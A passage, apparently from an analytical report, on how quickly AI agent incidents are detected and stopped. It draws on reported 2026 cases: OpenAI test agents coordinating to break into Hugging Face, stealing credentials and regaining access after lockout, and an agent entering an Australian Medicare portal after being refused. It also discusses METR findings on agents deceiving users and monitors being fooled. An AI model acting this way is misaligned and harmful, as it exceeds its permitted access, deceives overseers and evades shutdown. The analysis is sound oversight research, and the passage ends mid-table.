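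OpenAI's monitoring had produced several signals by then. Around 26 May, an internal team saw an agent using the message board and noticed some forbidden internet access. The alarm of 27 June followed, and on 5 July another alarm led responders to evidence that agents had gained administrator rights in the package service. OpenAI repaired the service and resumed the hacking tests on 7 July. OpenAI says the people in charge of incident response didn't then see how significant the messages between agents were. The staff at Three Mile Island also had alarms but didn't diagnose the problem correctly. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) says OpenAI missed warning signs and failed to act on them.

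OpenAI has a monitor that reads models' written reasoning, and has since extended it to training runs and tests. OpenAI says this monitor would have paged its security team more than a day before the break-in. That is plausible, because many agents wrote openly about cheating. But OpenAI made the claim about an incident it had already studied, and it doesn't report how often the monitor raises false alarms. OpenAI also now expects staff who get a page to pause the activity if they can't establish within 30 minutes that the alarm is false. This rule addresses what went wrong on 27 June more directly than the monitor does.

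The third barrier was the agents themselves. OpenAI had launched tens of thousands, and about 1,200 of them used the message board in July. Wijk and colleagues looked at the 533 agents that had been on the board for at least four hours before the attack, and found that over 90% quickly joined in. In their reasoning, agents acknowledged that the attack was unethical and outside their task, but joined to help the group learn how to cheat. OpenAI had trained the research model to be persistent, and found that its agents rarely gave up. They mostly discussed tasks that no model had ever solved, although this may partly reflect the extra time they spent on those tasks.

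Many runs ended at about the same time, around the start of 12 July, and Wijk and colleagues don't know why. The number of recovered actions fell by half that day, so an unexplained event that nobody had listed as a barrier probably slowed the attack more than any of the first three barriers. A modeller should treat these runs as censored rather than as safe stops.

Hugging Face uses language models to sort its security signals, and a combination of signals exposed the intrusion. Its disclosure does not include the time of the first alarm. According to the disclosure, the intruders spread "over a weekend", and Hugging Face has since changed its alerts so that serious ones reach a responder within minutes on any day. This suggests that an alert probably went unanswered until someone came in on Monday.

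Hugging Face's analysts then tried to examine the attack with commercial AI models, but the models' safeguards blocked the requests because they contained real attack commands. The analysts switched to an open-weight model on their own machines, which let them finish in hours what would usually take days. The disclosure doesn't state how long the refusals delayed the analysis. An operator could run a drill to check whether its usual models will analyse an attack.

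On 13 July, Hugging Face cut off the agents' access by closing the routes they had used, rebuilding the affected servers and replacing the stolen credentials. These steps did not stop the agents themselves, which were running at OpenAI. On 19 July, agents based on a different unreleased model found keys that earlier agents had left in OpenAI's package service and used them to regain administrator rights there.

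That set off OpenAI's alarm at 12:03. By 14:43 an agent had read 956 stored secrets, including credentials for sensors of OpenAI's security monitoring tool. An hour later agents had full control of an underlying server. Responders began stopping the runs at 17:37. OpenAI reported that the research model's whole family was shut down by 23 July, but then found another copy running and stopped it on 29 July. OpenAI's Tr was therefore 5.6 hours, four days or ten days, depending on which of these three stops is counted.

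### Barriers that failed together

The package service was part of two barriers. It was supposed to let agents install software without reaching the internet. Agents also used it to exchange messages, although they were meant to work separately. Once they could communicate, agents that started later found stolen credentials, working tools and assignments left for them. The flaw in isolation therefore also made each agent less likely to stop.

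OpenAI also weakened two barriers by testing the models without its usual safeguards. Its customers' agents are instructed to stay within bounds, and a second model can review risky actions before they take effect. In preliminary experiments, OpenAI found that its production instructions and software could cut the models' tendency to break into infrastructure during ExploitGym by more than a factor of 100. The reviewing model would have flagged most of the dangerous actions in each run it was tried on. Neither safeguard was in place in July, so agents were more likely to attempt something out of scope and OpenAI was less likely to notice.

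A made-up example shows how much this can distort an event tree's estimates. Suppose the safeguards are off in one run in ten, and in those runs the monitoring always fails and the agents never stop on their own. In the other runs, each of these two barriers fails 5% of the time, independently. Across all runs, each barrier fails 14.5% of the time, and multiplying the two rates gives a joint failure rate of 2.1%. The true joint rate is 10.2%, nearly five times as high. The tree should therefore branch first on whether the safeguards are on.

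Hugging Face's defences had their own logs and staff, and did not depend on the package service or OpenAI's test settings. This independence is probably more useful than another monitor at OpenAI would have been, although it protects only what Hugging Face can see.

### Two organisations, two clocks

Both companies' delays can be measured from the same event, the first secrets to leave a Hugging Face server. Hugging Face's total delay, Td + Tr, was about 58 hours, if the last recovered action marks the cut-off. OpenAI's alarm came after 199 hours and its first shutdowns after 205. For harm inside Hugging Face, the faster of the two organisations decides whether the shutdown is timely:

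min(delay at Hugging Face, delay at OpenAI) < Th.

This doesn't work for harm elsewhere, because Hugging Face could only lock the agents out of its own systems. Of the two companies, only OpenAI could stop them from attacking anyone else.

At first, neither company knew that they were investigating the same incident. Hugging Face's disclosure said that it hadn't identified the model behind the attack. OpenAI contacted Hugging Face the next day, but as a customer asking whether its own data was affected. Willison (2026) notes in *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* that OpenAI found out on 20 July, when its staff asked Hugging Face to cancel some credentials they had found among the agents' files. Hugging Face replied that it had already cancelled them because an intruder had stolen them. Hugging Face had also found OpenAI's server name during its investigation.

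A model with two organisations therefore needs an attribution delay, the time from when one organisation discovers the attack until the other learns that its agents are responsible. In this incident the delay was about a week. If Hugging Face had been able to trace the agents and call OpenAI on 13 July, OpenAI could have started its shutdown nearly six days sooner, before the agents took over more of OpenAI's systems.

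### What one incident says about probabilities

A barrier's failure in this case doesn't justify giving it a failure probability of 1 in the tree. One failure in one attempt would normally exclude only failure probabilities below 5%, at the usual 95% confidence, and this case doesn't exclude even those because of how it was selected. OpenAI's staff had three chances to stop the agents before the break-in and never stopped them for good. But an incident gets as far as Hugging Face only if every earlier chance to stop it has failed, so this record would look the same whether responders usually stop such runs or almost never do.

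The large number of agents doesn't make the estimate much more reliable either. If the 533 agents had decided independently, the share that joined would be accurate to within about three percentage points. But they ran on only a few models and read the same messages, so for most purposes they count as one observation. In another run, the first few messages might have led the group to act differently.

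The incident is only slightly more informative about durations. If total delays at companies like Hugging Face are exponentially distributed, one observation of 58 hours is compatible with an average between 16 hours and 95 days.

The intrusion is much better evidence about the shape of the tree than about its probabilities. It proves that agents can get through all of the first three barriers, and it shows which barriers share a cause. It also adds two branches that an analyst might have left out: whether staff understand an alarm, and whether two victims of the same agents find each other. To estimate the probabilities, OpenAI can rerun the same test many times with one safeguard changed. Its comparison of production and test settings is a start, but the results are preliminary and OpenAI hasn't published the number of runs.

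### How the choice of harm changes the answer

Whether Hugging Face stopped the agents in time depends on which harms count. According to OpenAI, the agents ran code on 41 of Hugging Face's production servers and downloaded four private code repositories. *More on the OpenAI Agent's Attack on Hugging Face* (Schneier, 2026) quotes Hugging Face's finding that the only customer content they reached was five datasets, apparently related to the test. Hugging Face found no tampering with public models or datasets.

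Each harm's Th in the table comes from the incident and is measured from when the first secrets were stolen. The table treats Hugging Face's total delay as exponentially distributed, so the chance of a timely shutdown is 1 − exp(−Th / average delay). One column uses the observed delay of 58 hours as the average. The other uses six hours, an invented figure for what faster weekend alerts might achieve.

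| Harm treated as irreversible | Th, hours | Average delay of 58 hours | Average delay of 6 hours |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Agents share the first stolen credentials | 0.4 | 1% | 7% |
| An agent runs a command on a production server | 11.5 | 18% | 85% |
| Administrator-level access | about 19 | 29% | 96% |
| Private source code leaves the company | 44 | 54% | more than 99% |
| Lasting damage to data or public models | more than 58 | at least 63% | more than 99% |

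The order of the rows is fairly reliable, but the percentages in the middle column aren't. The chance of saving the source code would be 94% with an average of 16 hours and 2% with an average of 95 days.

The last row is also too reassuring, because these agents did not appear to be trying to destroy anything. Hugging Face believes they were trying to get the test's answers, while Wijk and colleagues think they were mainly trying to learn how the scoring worked. Adrien Carreira of Hugging Face, quoted in Fortune, said that whenever the agents called a destructive cloud function, they used a mode that only simulates the result. SC Media's vendor found that the agents' tools went well beyond what the test required. Agents with the same tools and a destructive aim might have done lasting damage soon after they gained administrator-level access. Th would then be about 19 hours, and the chance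 of a timely shutdown would be 29% instead of at least 63%.

The first row, by contrast, may be too pessimistic. A stolen credential does harm only if someone uses it before it expires or the owner cancels it. If it expires after an hour, a thief has at most an hour to use it, even if it is stolen on a Saturday and nobody reads the alert until Monday. According to SC Media, one cloud credential that the agents left in a public file was valid for about six hours after it was issued, while a database credential in the same collection had no expiry date.

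## The Medicare portal case and the incidents not yet found

About three weeks before the break-in at Hugging Face, another OpenAI agent got into a portal run by the Australian government. Hugging Face found its intruders within days, but the Australian agency learned of the access only from an email almost three months later.

The agent ran on an experimental model that OpenAI didn't intend to release, without the full safeguards of its public products. One of its training tasks was to find out how much the government spent per person on medicines for skin conditions in the state of Victoria. According to OpenAI's statement, much of which appears in IT-Online's *OpenAI promises to do better after Australian breaches* (2026), the model was supposed to use published figures. When it had trouble finding them, it got into the non-public part of the Medicare Statistics Reporting Service, a portal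 of the public health insurance programme. It ran commands there, retrieved internal files and wrote files of its own. OpenAI found no evidence that it had reached anyone's medical records.

### From access to public disclosure

The most precise dates come from emails and text messages that the government tabled in parliament in November. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) lists these dates in Australian Eastern Standard Time. The source for the contact on 22 September is Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI's agent got into a Medicare portal in June* (2026), a blog post that draws on the Guardian's reporting.

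| Event | Date in 2026 | Days since access |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Agent enters the portal | 19 June, 4–5 a.m. | 0 |
| OpenAI's security team has documented the incident | by 12 August | 54 |
| OpenAI emails Services Australia, which runs the portal | 10 September, 2:42 a.m. | 83 |
| Services Australia sees the email | 11 September, 2:12 p.m. | 84 |
| Services Australia confirms the flaw | 15 September | 88 |
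| The prime minister's office has been told | 19 September | 92 |
| Services Australia first contacts OpenAI | 22 September | 95 |
| The government tells the public | 24 September | 97 |

Most accounts date the access to 18 June, because it was still the 18th in the United States. Infobae's *Australia obligará a OpenAI y a otras empresas de IA* (2026) gives 11 August for the detection, probably for the same reason. The count of 84 days from 18 June to 10 September mixes an American date with an Australian one. Using Australian dates throughout, detection took 54 days, notice to the agency another 29, and public disclosure another 14. The first two figures are approximate, because the documents show only that OpenAI knew by 12 August. It may have known a little earlier, which would shorten the detection delay and lengthen the wait for notice.

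These three delays matter for different harms. By August the agent's run was over and recorded in a log, so nobody could have shut it down in time, however fast they responded. But the portal still had the flaw, and the notification delay determined how long somebody else could have used it. HeadTopics' *Australia to introduce mandatory AI safety standards and criminal penalties* reports that Australia's home affairs minister, Tony Burke, said the time between detecting a software flaw and exploiting it had fallen from about two and a half years to about 10 hours. The agency was left uninformed for 29 days, which is a long time even if the true figure is much longer than 10 hours.

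OpenAI says it was waiting until it could give the agencies a detailed account, but the account it gave was inaccurate. In its email of 10 September, OpenAI reported no evidence that the model had accessed credentials, but the list accompanying its statement of 28 September, *How we will do better for Australia* (2026), included credentials among the things the model had retrieved. The Straits Times' *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches but avoids full public glare* reports that Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, told a parliamentary hearing in Sydney on 6 October that the company had learned it is better to inform people "even with partial information".

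The government was slow too. OpenAI had emailed an inbox for public tip-offs that staff checked once a day, and the message sat there for 35 hours. A modeller should count the notification delay until someone who can act has read the message. For a decision that only the prime minister's office could take, the delay was 38 days instead of 29.

### The other incidents of 2026

Several other organisations disclosed similar incidents that summer, mostly with fewer dates. Anthropic's models got into the systems of three outside organisations during tests in which they had unintended internet access. Anadolu Agency reported in July that these tests dated back to April. Google's Gemini hacked several systems by guessing login details, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI sorry for Australia hack, wants to rebuild trust*. The Ukrainian-language site bzh.life dates that incident to May and says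 it involved three companies, but the site is a weak source for either claim.

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, also had an incident. In 10 of 122 runs of a hacking evaluation, it found 19 actions involving real people or organisations. CIR Magazine's *AI agents cross test boundaries in govt assessment* attributes 17 of them to Anthropic's Mythos 5 and two to GPT-5.6 Sol. AISI had given the agents open internet access and switched off the developers' safeguards against hacking, so the 8% of runs affected does not indicate the rate in ordinary use.

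The disclosure dates for Anthropic and AISI come from Sibenco, and all delays in the table run from the first unapproved action.

| Case | Who found it | Detection delay | Notice to those affected | Public disclosure |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| OpenAI, Medicare portal | OpenAI, in a log review | 54 days | 83 days | 97 days |
| Anthropic, three organisations | Anthropic | – | – | 30 July, three to four months after the earliest |
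| Google, three companies | – | – | – | by 24 September, less than five months |
| UK AISI, 10 runs | AISI | –; contained in about an hour | – | 4 August |

The table has no row for Meta because *Albanese calls OpenAI agent's Medicare breach 'unacceptable'* (Jose and Thomas, 2026) mentions that Meta disclosed an incident but gives no dates.

Only the Medicare row has all three delays. AISI's one-hour figure measures containment and doesn't show how long the first of the 19 actions went unnoticed, so it can't be compared with OpenAI's 54 days. Disclosure dates are the easiest to find but the least useful for a timeline model, because a company can detect an incident in a minute and announce it four months later.

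As far as the published accounts show, the affected organisation did not raise the alarm in any of these rows. Albanese said the Australian investigation would look at why the government's systems had missed the breach. The record therefore depends heavily on developers searching their own tests, and 21 of the 22 incidents in Bouke's audit came from tests or training rather than ordinary use.

### Why detected incidents make delays look short

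Even with every cell filled in, the table would understate how long detection takes, because it can't include incidents that nobody has found yet. If an incident from June is discovered next March, its detection delay will be nine months, but it will be missing from the table until then.

Statisticians call this truncation. A truncated incident is missing from the data, and the analyst doesn't know it exists, whereas a censored incident stays in the data with a lower limit on its time.

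Suppose detection delays are exponentially distributed with an average of 90 days, and each of 100 incidents has been open to discovery for 60 days. About 49 of them have been found. Their delays are all under 60 days and average about 27. An analyst who used this average as an estimate for all 100 incidents would think detection was more than three times as fast as it is.

The same effect makes recent months look safer than they were. The AI Incident Database, a public collection of reports, files the Medicare case under 18 June, although the public heard of it only in late September. Anyone who counted June's incidents in August would have missed it. With an average delay of 90 days, people have found 86% of the incidents that began 180 days ago but only 28% of those that began 30 days ago. Even if incidents happened at a constant rate, a chart of known incidents by starting date would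 show them becoming rarer.

### How to correct for truncation

If the analyst knew that 51 incidents were still undetected, this would be a simple censoring problem. The analyst could divide the total time that all 100 incidents spent undetected, about 4,380 days, by the 49 detections, which gives about 90 days. This works in a drill, where the organisers know how many incidents they planted.

With truncated data the analyst has only the 49 detected delays, but does know that each had to be under 60 days to appear. The correction divides the probability of each delay by the chance that the incident would have been detected within the window, and then looks for the true average that fits best. For exponential delays with true average μ and a window of c days, the detected incidents should average

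μ − c / (exp(c/μ) − 1).

Setting c to 60 and μ to 90 gives 26.7. Working backwards from an observed average is much less reliable:

| Average among detected incidents | True average it implies |
| --- | --- |
| 25 days | 59 days |
| 26.7 days | 90 days |
| 28 days | 150 days |
| 29 days | 300 days |
| 30 days or more | no finite value fits |

A three-day difference in the observed average changes the estimate from two months to five. With 20 detected incidents, chance alone moves the observed average by about four days either way, so the data are compatible with any value from 41 days up. Around 300 detected incidents would narrow the range to between 70 and 130 days. Nobody has 300 comparable AI incidents, so for now the correction is mainly useful as a warning that little can be inferred from the detected delays.

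Real incidents also have windows of different lengths. An incident from 19 June had 97 days to come to light by 24 September, while one from 1 September had 23. The same correction works if each delay gets its own window.

The estimate of incidents not yet found still depends on the assumed shape of the delay distribution. Without that assumption, the data can show only the relative frequency of delays up to the longest observation window. For example, six months of data cannot show whether a quarter of all incidents take more than a year to find.

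### Incidents that no correction can reveal

The correction estimates how many incidents that have already happened will be detected later, but it can't count those that nobody will ever detect. Suppose that, besides the 100 incidents in the example, another 900 left no trace. The analyst would still see the same 49 delays, calculate the same average of 90 days, and estimate a total of 100 incidents.

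An incident can leave no trace because the agent hid it or because nobody was recording. Bouke treats concealment as a form of missing data, which makes agents seem less likely to attempt something out of scope and less likely to succeed. In August, 29 members of the US House of Representatives asked OpenAI about a Reuters report that monitoring systems had been disconnected during some earlier tests, according to Business Standard's *US House Democrats seek answers from OpenAI, Anthropic over rogue AI agents*. If no other log covered those tests, a later search cannot recover what the agents did.

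To learn about undetectable incidents, an operator has to stage out-of-scope actions, including hidden ones, and count how many the monitors and log searches find. This gives a detection rate only for the kinds of action the operator thought to stage.

### Rules that wait for harm

Some incidents known to a developer never reach the public record because no rule requires a report. When OpenAI found the Medicare access, it could choose whether to tell anyone, as it and Anthropic later acknowledged to the Australian parliament, according to The Standard's *Australia to mandate AI breach reporting, create regulator after OpenAI breach*.

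Laws elsewhere do require reports, but often only after harm. In *Stress-testing AI incident escalation*, Gomez, Harré and colleagues (2026) proposed eight criteria for deciding which AI incidents need an international response, tested them on ten incidents, and used the results to look for gaps in existing rules. They found that the European Union's AI Act and SB 53, a Californian law on the most advanced models, require reports mostly when there is harm. Under SB 53, the theft of a model's weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) has to be reported only if it causes death, injury or property damage. Other thresholds in the law are more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage. The only trigger Gomez and colleagues found that clearly applies without confirmed harm is a model deceiving its developer to subvert controls.

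The Medicare case would probably have met none of these tests. The agent took aggregate statistics and internal files, and injured nobody. It bypassed blocks on someone else's website, but nobody has reported that it deceived OpenAI.

A reporting threshold based on harm would seriously bias estimates of the chance of a timely shutdown. In the first example of an incident timeline, 52% of incidents ended in a timely shutdown and 48% in irreversible harm. If operators had to report only the harmful ones, the regulator would receive 48 reports from every 100 incidents, none of them about an agent that was stopped in time. Detection would also look slower, because the average delay in that example is 12 hours across all incidents but about 16 hours among those that ended in harm, assuming that people eventually detect those too.

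Truncation makes delays look shorter, while a harm threshold makes them look longer. There is no reason to expect these errors to cancel, because the first depends on how long people have been looking and the second on how fast harm develops.

Gomez and colleagues argue that incidents should be reported before harm is confirmed when three conditions hold: there is little time to intervene, severe and irreversible harm is likely without action, and no single organisation can see both the danger and the damage. They cite the World Health Organization's rules, which require countries to report any case of smallpox. The Medicare case fits the third condition well. OpenAI had a log of the agent's commands, Services Australia had the server, and the agency could not investigate until it heard from OpenAI. But the case might not have qualified for immediate escalation even under their proposal,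 because it doesn't meet the second condition.

Their framework has one criterion for near misses and another that groups incidents with a shared cause. SB 53 has no such grouping rule. The review that found the Medicare access also found activity at three other Australian health and crime statistics sites, and OpenAI later gave notice of a sixth government site, according to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI's Jason Kwon Apologizes to Australia's AI Inquiry Over Agents' Access* (2026). Each incident looks minor alone, but together they suggest that models trained to find information will sometimes keep looking after a website has refused them access.

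Australia may go further than either law. In November its government accepted 18 recommendations from a review of the case, including one to consider mandatory, time-bound reporting of misaligned behaviour and hacking by agents. The wording quoted in Bot Mutiny's *Australia to Require AI Incident Reporting and Weigh Criminal Law Changes* (2026) doesn't mention harm. The recommendations create no duty and set no start date, as EconoTimes' *Australia Accepts 18 AI Review Recommendations on Cyber Risks* (2026) notes, but the government plans to introduce legislation in 2027.

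The deadline's effect will depend largely on when it starts. A deadline that runs from detection could have cut the 29 days before OpenAI's email to two or three, but it would not have shortened the 54 days before detection. It could even discourage companies from searching old logs, because they would have to report any incidents they found. The Australian government expects to give companies some protection from penalties if they report promptly, which should reduce this disincentive. A duty to search old logs would address it more directly.

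### What log searches add

OpenAI found the Medicare access only because, after the Hugging Face intrusion, it went back through billions of evaluation and training runs. The company is now reviewing tests back to November 2025. Bot Mutiny reports that this costs more than $500,000 a day, by OpenAI's own figure.

A search finds incidents that live monitoring missed, but including them distorts the data on detection delays. The 54 days in the Medicare case mostly measure how long it took OpenAI to start looking. Had the search begun a month later, the delay would have been about 84 days with the same monitors. If a company searches a year of logs and incidents are spread evenly over that year, the ones it finds will have an average delay of about six months, however good its monitors are. Its published detection times would then get worse even though it knew about more incidents. Analysts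 should keep incidents found by search separate from those found by live monitoring, and use only the second group to estimate how fast the monitors work.

The overlap between the two groups can also be used to estimate how many incidents are still missing. Suppose live monitoring caught 20 incidents in a period, a later search of the same period found 40, and 10 appear on both lists. The monitor caught 10 of the search's 40, or a quarter. If it also caught a quarter of all incidents, there were about 80, of which 50 are known and 30 are still missing. The estimate assumes that the search and the monitor miss incidents independently. If both look for the same warning signs, they will find the same easy cases, so the overlap will be too large and the estimated total too low. The estimate also leaves out incidents that neither method could ever find.

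OpenAI says its current monitoring would have detected the Medicare activity and paged its staff. It made the same kind of claim, also in hindsight, about the Hugging Face intrusion. Somewhat better evidence for the monitoring came just before the October hearing, when OpenAI told the New South Wales government about another hack within 48 hours. Kwon credited the new real-time monitoring, according to The News International's *OpenAI admits ‘not good enough’ response to Australia government hacks*. This is a single case, and the 48 hours may count from detection rather than from the access itself.

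At the same hearing, Anthropic's head of safeguards, Dave Orr, said that the company had searched hundreds of millions of transcripts and found no similar breaches of Australian government sites. The strength of this evidence depends on how often such a search recognises a breach. If it had a 50% chance of recognising each breach, independently of the others, it would have about a 3% chance of missing all of five breaches. A clean result would then make five or more breaches unlikely, but the search could easily have missed one or two.

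## METR's review and the crisis exercises on shutting down an AI system

The agent's run had ended by the time OpenAI found the Medicare access in its logs. If an alarm comes while an agent is still running, the outcome depends on the response delay, Tr, which has five stages: confirming that the alarm is real, escalating it to a person with the authority to stop the system, getting a decision, carrying out the shutdown, and checking that no copy is still running. The time-reliability curve for reactor operators covers only the first stage.

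### From the alarm to the last copy

Few organisations publish separate times for these stages, so this example uses made-up ones. Each stage independently has a 90% chance of taking its usual time and a 10% chance of taking its slow time.

| Stage | Usual time, minutes | Slow time, minutes | Mean | Standard deviation |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Confirm | 20 | 120 | 30 | 30 |
| Escalate | 10 | 110 | 20 | 30 |
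| Decide | 60 | 360 | 90 | 90 |
| Act | 5 | 25 | 7 | 6 |
| Check for copies | 180 | 480 | 210 | 90 |

Before the check, the usual times for the four stages add up to 95 minutes, but the average total is 147 minutes, and all four stages run at their usual speed in only 66% of incidents. The decision accounts for 61% of the average and 82% of the variance. Halving the decision time would cut the average by 45 minutes, compared with less than four minutes for halving the time to carry out the shutdown.

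The check doesn't delay a shutdown that has stopped everything, but if a copy survives, it keeps running until the check finds it. Suppose the first attempt misses a copy in 30% of incidents and the second attempt always succeeds. Tr then averages about six hours in those incidents and two and a half hours in the rest.

If the harm becomes irreversible four hours after the alarm, these are the chances of stopping every copy in time:

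| Change to the example | Chance of stopping every copy in time |
| --- | --- |
| None | 0.62 |
| The decision takes half as long | 0.68 |
| The first attempt misses a copy in 10% of incidents | 0.80 |
| The check takes a third as long | 0.82 |

In the first three rows, a surviving copy always runs past the deadline, because the check alone takes at least three hours.

The slow stages may also share a cause. If they are independent, all four stages before the check are slow in one incident in 10,000. If weekends slow all of them down, all four could be slow in one incident in ten, and the first attempt would come more than ten hours after the alarm.

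In July 2026, OpenAI's first shutdowns came 5.6 hours after the alarm, but the last copy ran for ten days, which shows how much the check can matter. In the example, OpenAI's new 30-minute rule for pausing doubtful activity would remove the waits for escalation and a decision. The first attempt would then always come within an hour, but the check would be no faster.

### METR's Frontier Risk Report

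In May 2026 METR published its Frontier Risk Report, which assessed whether AI agents inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI could run without permission and withstand attempts to stop them. The companies gave METR access to their most capable internal models and to unpublished information about how they used them. The assessment covered February and March 2026. According to its *Progress Report* (2026), METR examined what the agents could do, whether they would attempt harmful actions, and whether those attempts could succeed despite the companies' safeguards.

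METR judged ability using six benchmarks and eight open-ended challenges, one of which was to hack METR's infrastructure. Agents could complete some software projects that would take human experts days or weeks, as long as progress was easy to verify. They were much weaker at strategic judgement, stealth and anticipating an opponent. METR judged motive by looking at how agents had behaved in practice. On hard tasks, they routinely deceived people or overstepped limits to finish the task or appear to finish it. METR knew of no case outside artificial scenarios in which an agent had taken egregious actions to gain long-term power.

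METR judged it plausible that the agents were able and motivated to launch a minimal "rogue deployment", its term for agents that operate when nobody knows about them or has approved them. It also concluded that the agents could not have hidden a large one from an active investigation, or kept one running against a high-priority effort to shut it down. METR expected more robust rogue deployments to become substantially more plausible within months, so its conclusion applies only to the models of early 2026.

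The conclusion about shutdown also assumes that the company makes a high-priority effort. No such effort followed OpenAI's alarm of 27 June, because staff advised that the test could continue. A modeller can use METR's finding as evidence about acting and checking, but not about how long a company takes to confirm an alarm and decide what to do. The *Progress Report* gives no duration for the effort, and a shutdown that succeeds after a week would come too late to prevent many harms.

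METR found that the companies' monitoring had caught many harmful actions, but that its quality varied and it could be disabled or fooled. One METR researcher spent several weeks inside Anthropic acting as a misbehaving model and got past the existing monitors with modest effort. Monitors that also read the researcher's notes and brainstorming would have caught the researcher almost immediately. The most advanced models rely on written reasoning for hard tasks, so METR thinks it would be very hard for them to evade monitors that read this reasoning. A detection delay measured with such a monitor is therefore valid only while the monitor is running and the agent still needs to write its reasoning down.

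The *Progress Report* doesn't state how much of each company's agent activity the monitors covered. *Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk* (Carlucci, Fillingham and colleagues, 2026) cites OpenAI's figure of about 99.9% coverage for its internal coding traffic. That figure leaves out other uses, such as the test that led to the Hugging Face intrusion.

### Whether monitoring could have caught every known incident

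METR's *Documented AI Agent Incidents* lists 44 cases in which agents knowingly acted against their users' intentions. It draws on three kinds of source:

- 18 cases from METR's own capability tests
- 24 from public documents, of which 21 come from Anthropic's reports on three of its models and three from an OpenAI blog post
- 2 that companies in the risk assessment shared anonymously

METR excluded tests designed to provoke misbehaviour. It graded each case on two four-tier scales, one for overreach, meaning how far the agent knowingly went beyond its task, and one for deception. The tiers are based on how much oversight would have been needed to catch or stop the agent. In 25 cases the agent both overreached and deceived someone, and in five of the 44 it took steps that could have fooled the user even on closer review. But no agent effectively disabled a monitor or erased the evidence from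 its logs, so METR concludes that routine monitoring could catch all the cases "if applied".

That conclusion partly reflects how METR found the cases. An agent that successfully erased its logs would probably not be on the list, because nobody would have noticed. METR acknowledges that companies may have missed or withheld much more severe incidents. Even if the 44 cases were a random sample, finding no effective concealment among them would only show, with 95% confidence, that the true rate is at most 6.6%. The sample isn't random, because METR chose its own 18 cases as the most interesting of more than 100 successful attempts at cheating.

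"Catch" also has no time limit here. Evidence in a log lets someone find an incident eventually, as OpenAI did with the Medicare portal, but a modeller would need to know how soon someone would have read the log.

The condition that someone applies the monitoring is hard to meet. The Institute for Security and Technology's *What We Knew Would Happen Is Happening* (2026) compares the incidents that Hugging Face and OpenAI, Anthropic, and the UK AI Security Institute disclosed that summer. In every incident, some safety classifiers were off, the agents had a route to the internet, and nobody was monitoring the agents in real time.

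### Crisis exercises and the missing threshold

The Institute for Security and Technology, an American think tank, ran two crisis exercises on loss of control in April and June 2025. According to *AI Loss of Control Risk* (Tkeshelashvili, Verma and Kelly, 2026), the institute wanted to test whether policymakers understood the subject less well than AI developers did, and the exercises showed a real gap in knowledge.

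The Institute for Security and Technology's *Responding to the Unknown* (2025) describes the first exercise, held on 8 April at a Johns Hopkins symposium in Washington. Participants played American agencies, including the CIA and the State Department, and foreign governments such as China's. They received ambiguous intelligence about a possible loss of control at an AI company, then signs of foreign interference and weaknesses in infrastructure, along with a hint that China might have built artificial general intelligence.

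The teams struggled to verify the intelligence, coordinate between agencies and agree on a proportionate response, which are problems of confirming, escalating and deciding. One participant, Peter Huang, said there was "no plan, no manual" for such an event. A year later, the Institute for Security and Technology wrote about both exercises and said that monitoring and response lagged well behind what AI systems could do.

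The institute published no times for any stage, so the exercises can't provide a distribution for Tr. The difficulties also depended on the scenario, since the organisers deliberately made the intelligence ambiguous. Future organisers could learn much more by recording when a team first accepts that the incident is real, when the person with authority hears about it, and when that person gives an order.

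*Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents* (Somani, Friedman and colleagues, 2025), a report from the American research institute RAND, found no clear threshold for when a loss of control incident should trigger an emergency response. AI companies' safety frameworks also differ on when to escalate a risk. Without a threshold, people have to argue about what would justify a shutdown while the agent is running, which is one reason decisions could take so long. The report recommends well-defined escalation protocols and regular exercises to test them.

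The decision may also have to go to the top of government. *Infinite Potential* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) summarises four runs of a RAND exercise in which participants acted as a committee of the US National Security Council and recommended a response. If a shutdown needs a committee's approval, Tr includes the time to convene it.

Tkeshelashvili and colleagues propose warning levels from 0, for normal operation, to 5, for a fundamental loss of control with few ways to contain the harm. Level 2 includes isolated incidents in real use. Level 4 includes widespread incidents, three or more warning signs in a single case, strategic concealment and measurable harm.

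The scale is hard to apply consistently. In August 2026 the institute rated the summer's incidents Level 2, although it found three warning signs in one of them: deception, manipulation and acquiring resources without authorisation. That rating makes sense if Level 4 requires everything on its list, but not if one item is enough. If a shutdown depended on the level, this ambiguity could delay responders by hours. A threshold that staff can check in a minute, such as any unapproved login to another organisation's system, would be more useful in an emergency.

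### Matching containment to severity

*AI Loss of Control Incident Management* (Gruetzemacher, 2026) divides incidents into three classes by how much disruption is justified to contain them. The scheme is for catastrophic risks, but Class 0 covers measures that a single company could take.

| Class | Examples of containment | What it requires |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | Isolate a system, or shut down as much as one data centre | No coordinated restrictions on infrastructure |
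| 1 | Shut down groups of computers or cloud regions, cut network connections | Control over the infrastructure that the AI depends on |
| 2 | Shut down electricity supply and production | Very high confidence and the highest political authority |

The more drastic the response, the longer the decision is likely to take. Gruetzemacher acknowledges that the confidence needed for Class 2 may be impossible to get quickly. Starting with a mild measure can also lose time if it fails. In the earlier example, suppose the check shows that a Class 0 measure hasn't contained the agent, and a Class 1 measure then requires another escalation and decision. Even if these take no longer than the first time, the second attempt comes almost eight hours after the alarm, on average.

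Gruetzemacher proposes automatic circuit-breakers for accidental incidents, such as a runaway interaction between AI systems. Stock exchanges already use them to halt trading when prices fall too fast, and operators can usually reset them soon afterwards. For an AI that resists control, he proposes a series of stronger measures that people authorise one by one and keep in place until they verify that the threat is gone.

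Responders may not know at first what kind of incident they are facing. In July, agents got past OpenAI's rebuilt package service in less than two days. Gruetzemacher warns that lifting containment before eliminating the threat essentially puts responders back where they started. A modeller should therefore keep an incident in the "thought contained" state of the earlier Markov chain until the final check, and only then move it to "shut down in time".

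### When stopping came too late or failed

*When AI Agents Act on Our Behalf* (Wang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) found real cases of both problems in two public databases of AI incidents. It sorted 695 incidents by what went wrong between people and the AI. In cases of "no timely intervention", a failure was visible, but nobody had a meaningful chance to stop the action before it took effect. In cases of "intervention or handoff failure", someone recognised the problem but tried and failed to stop the AI or hand control to a person.

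| Failure | All 695 incidents | 453 with low autonomy | 242 with high autonomy |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
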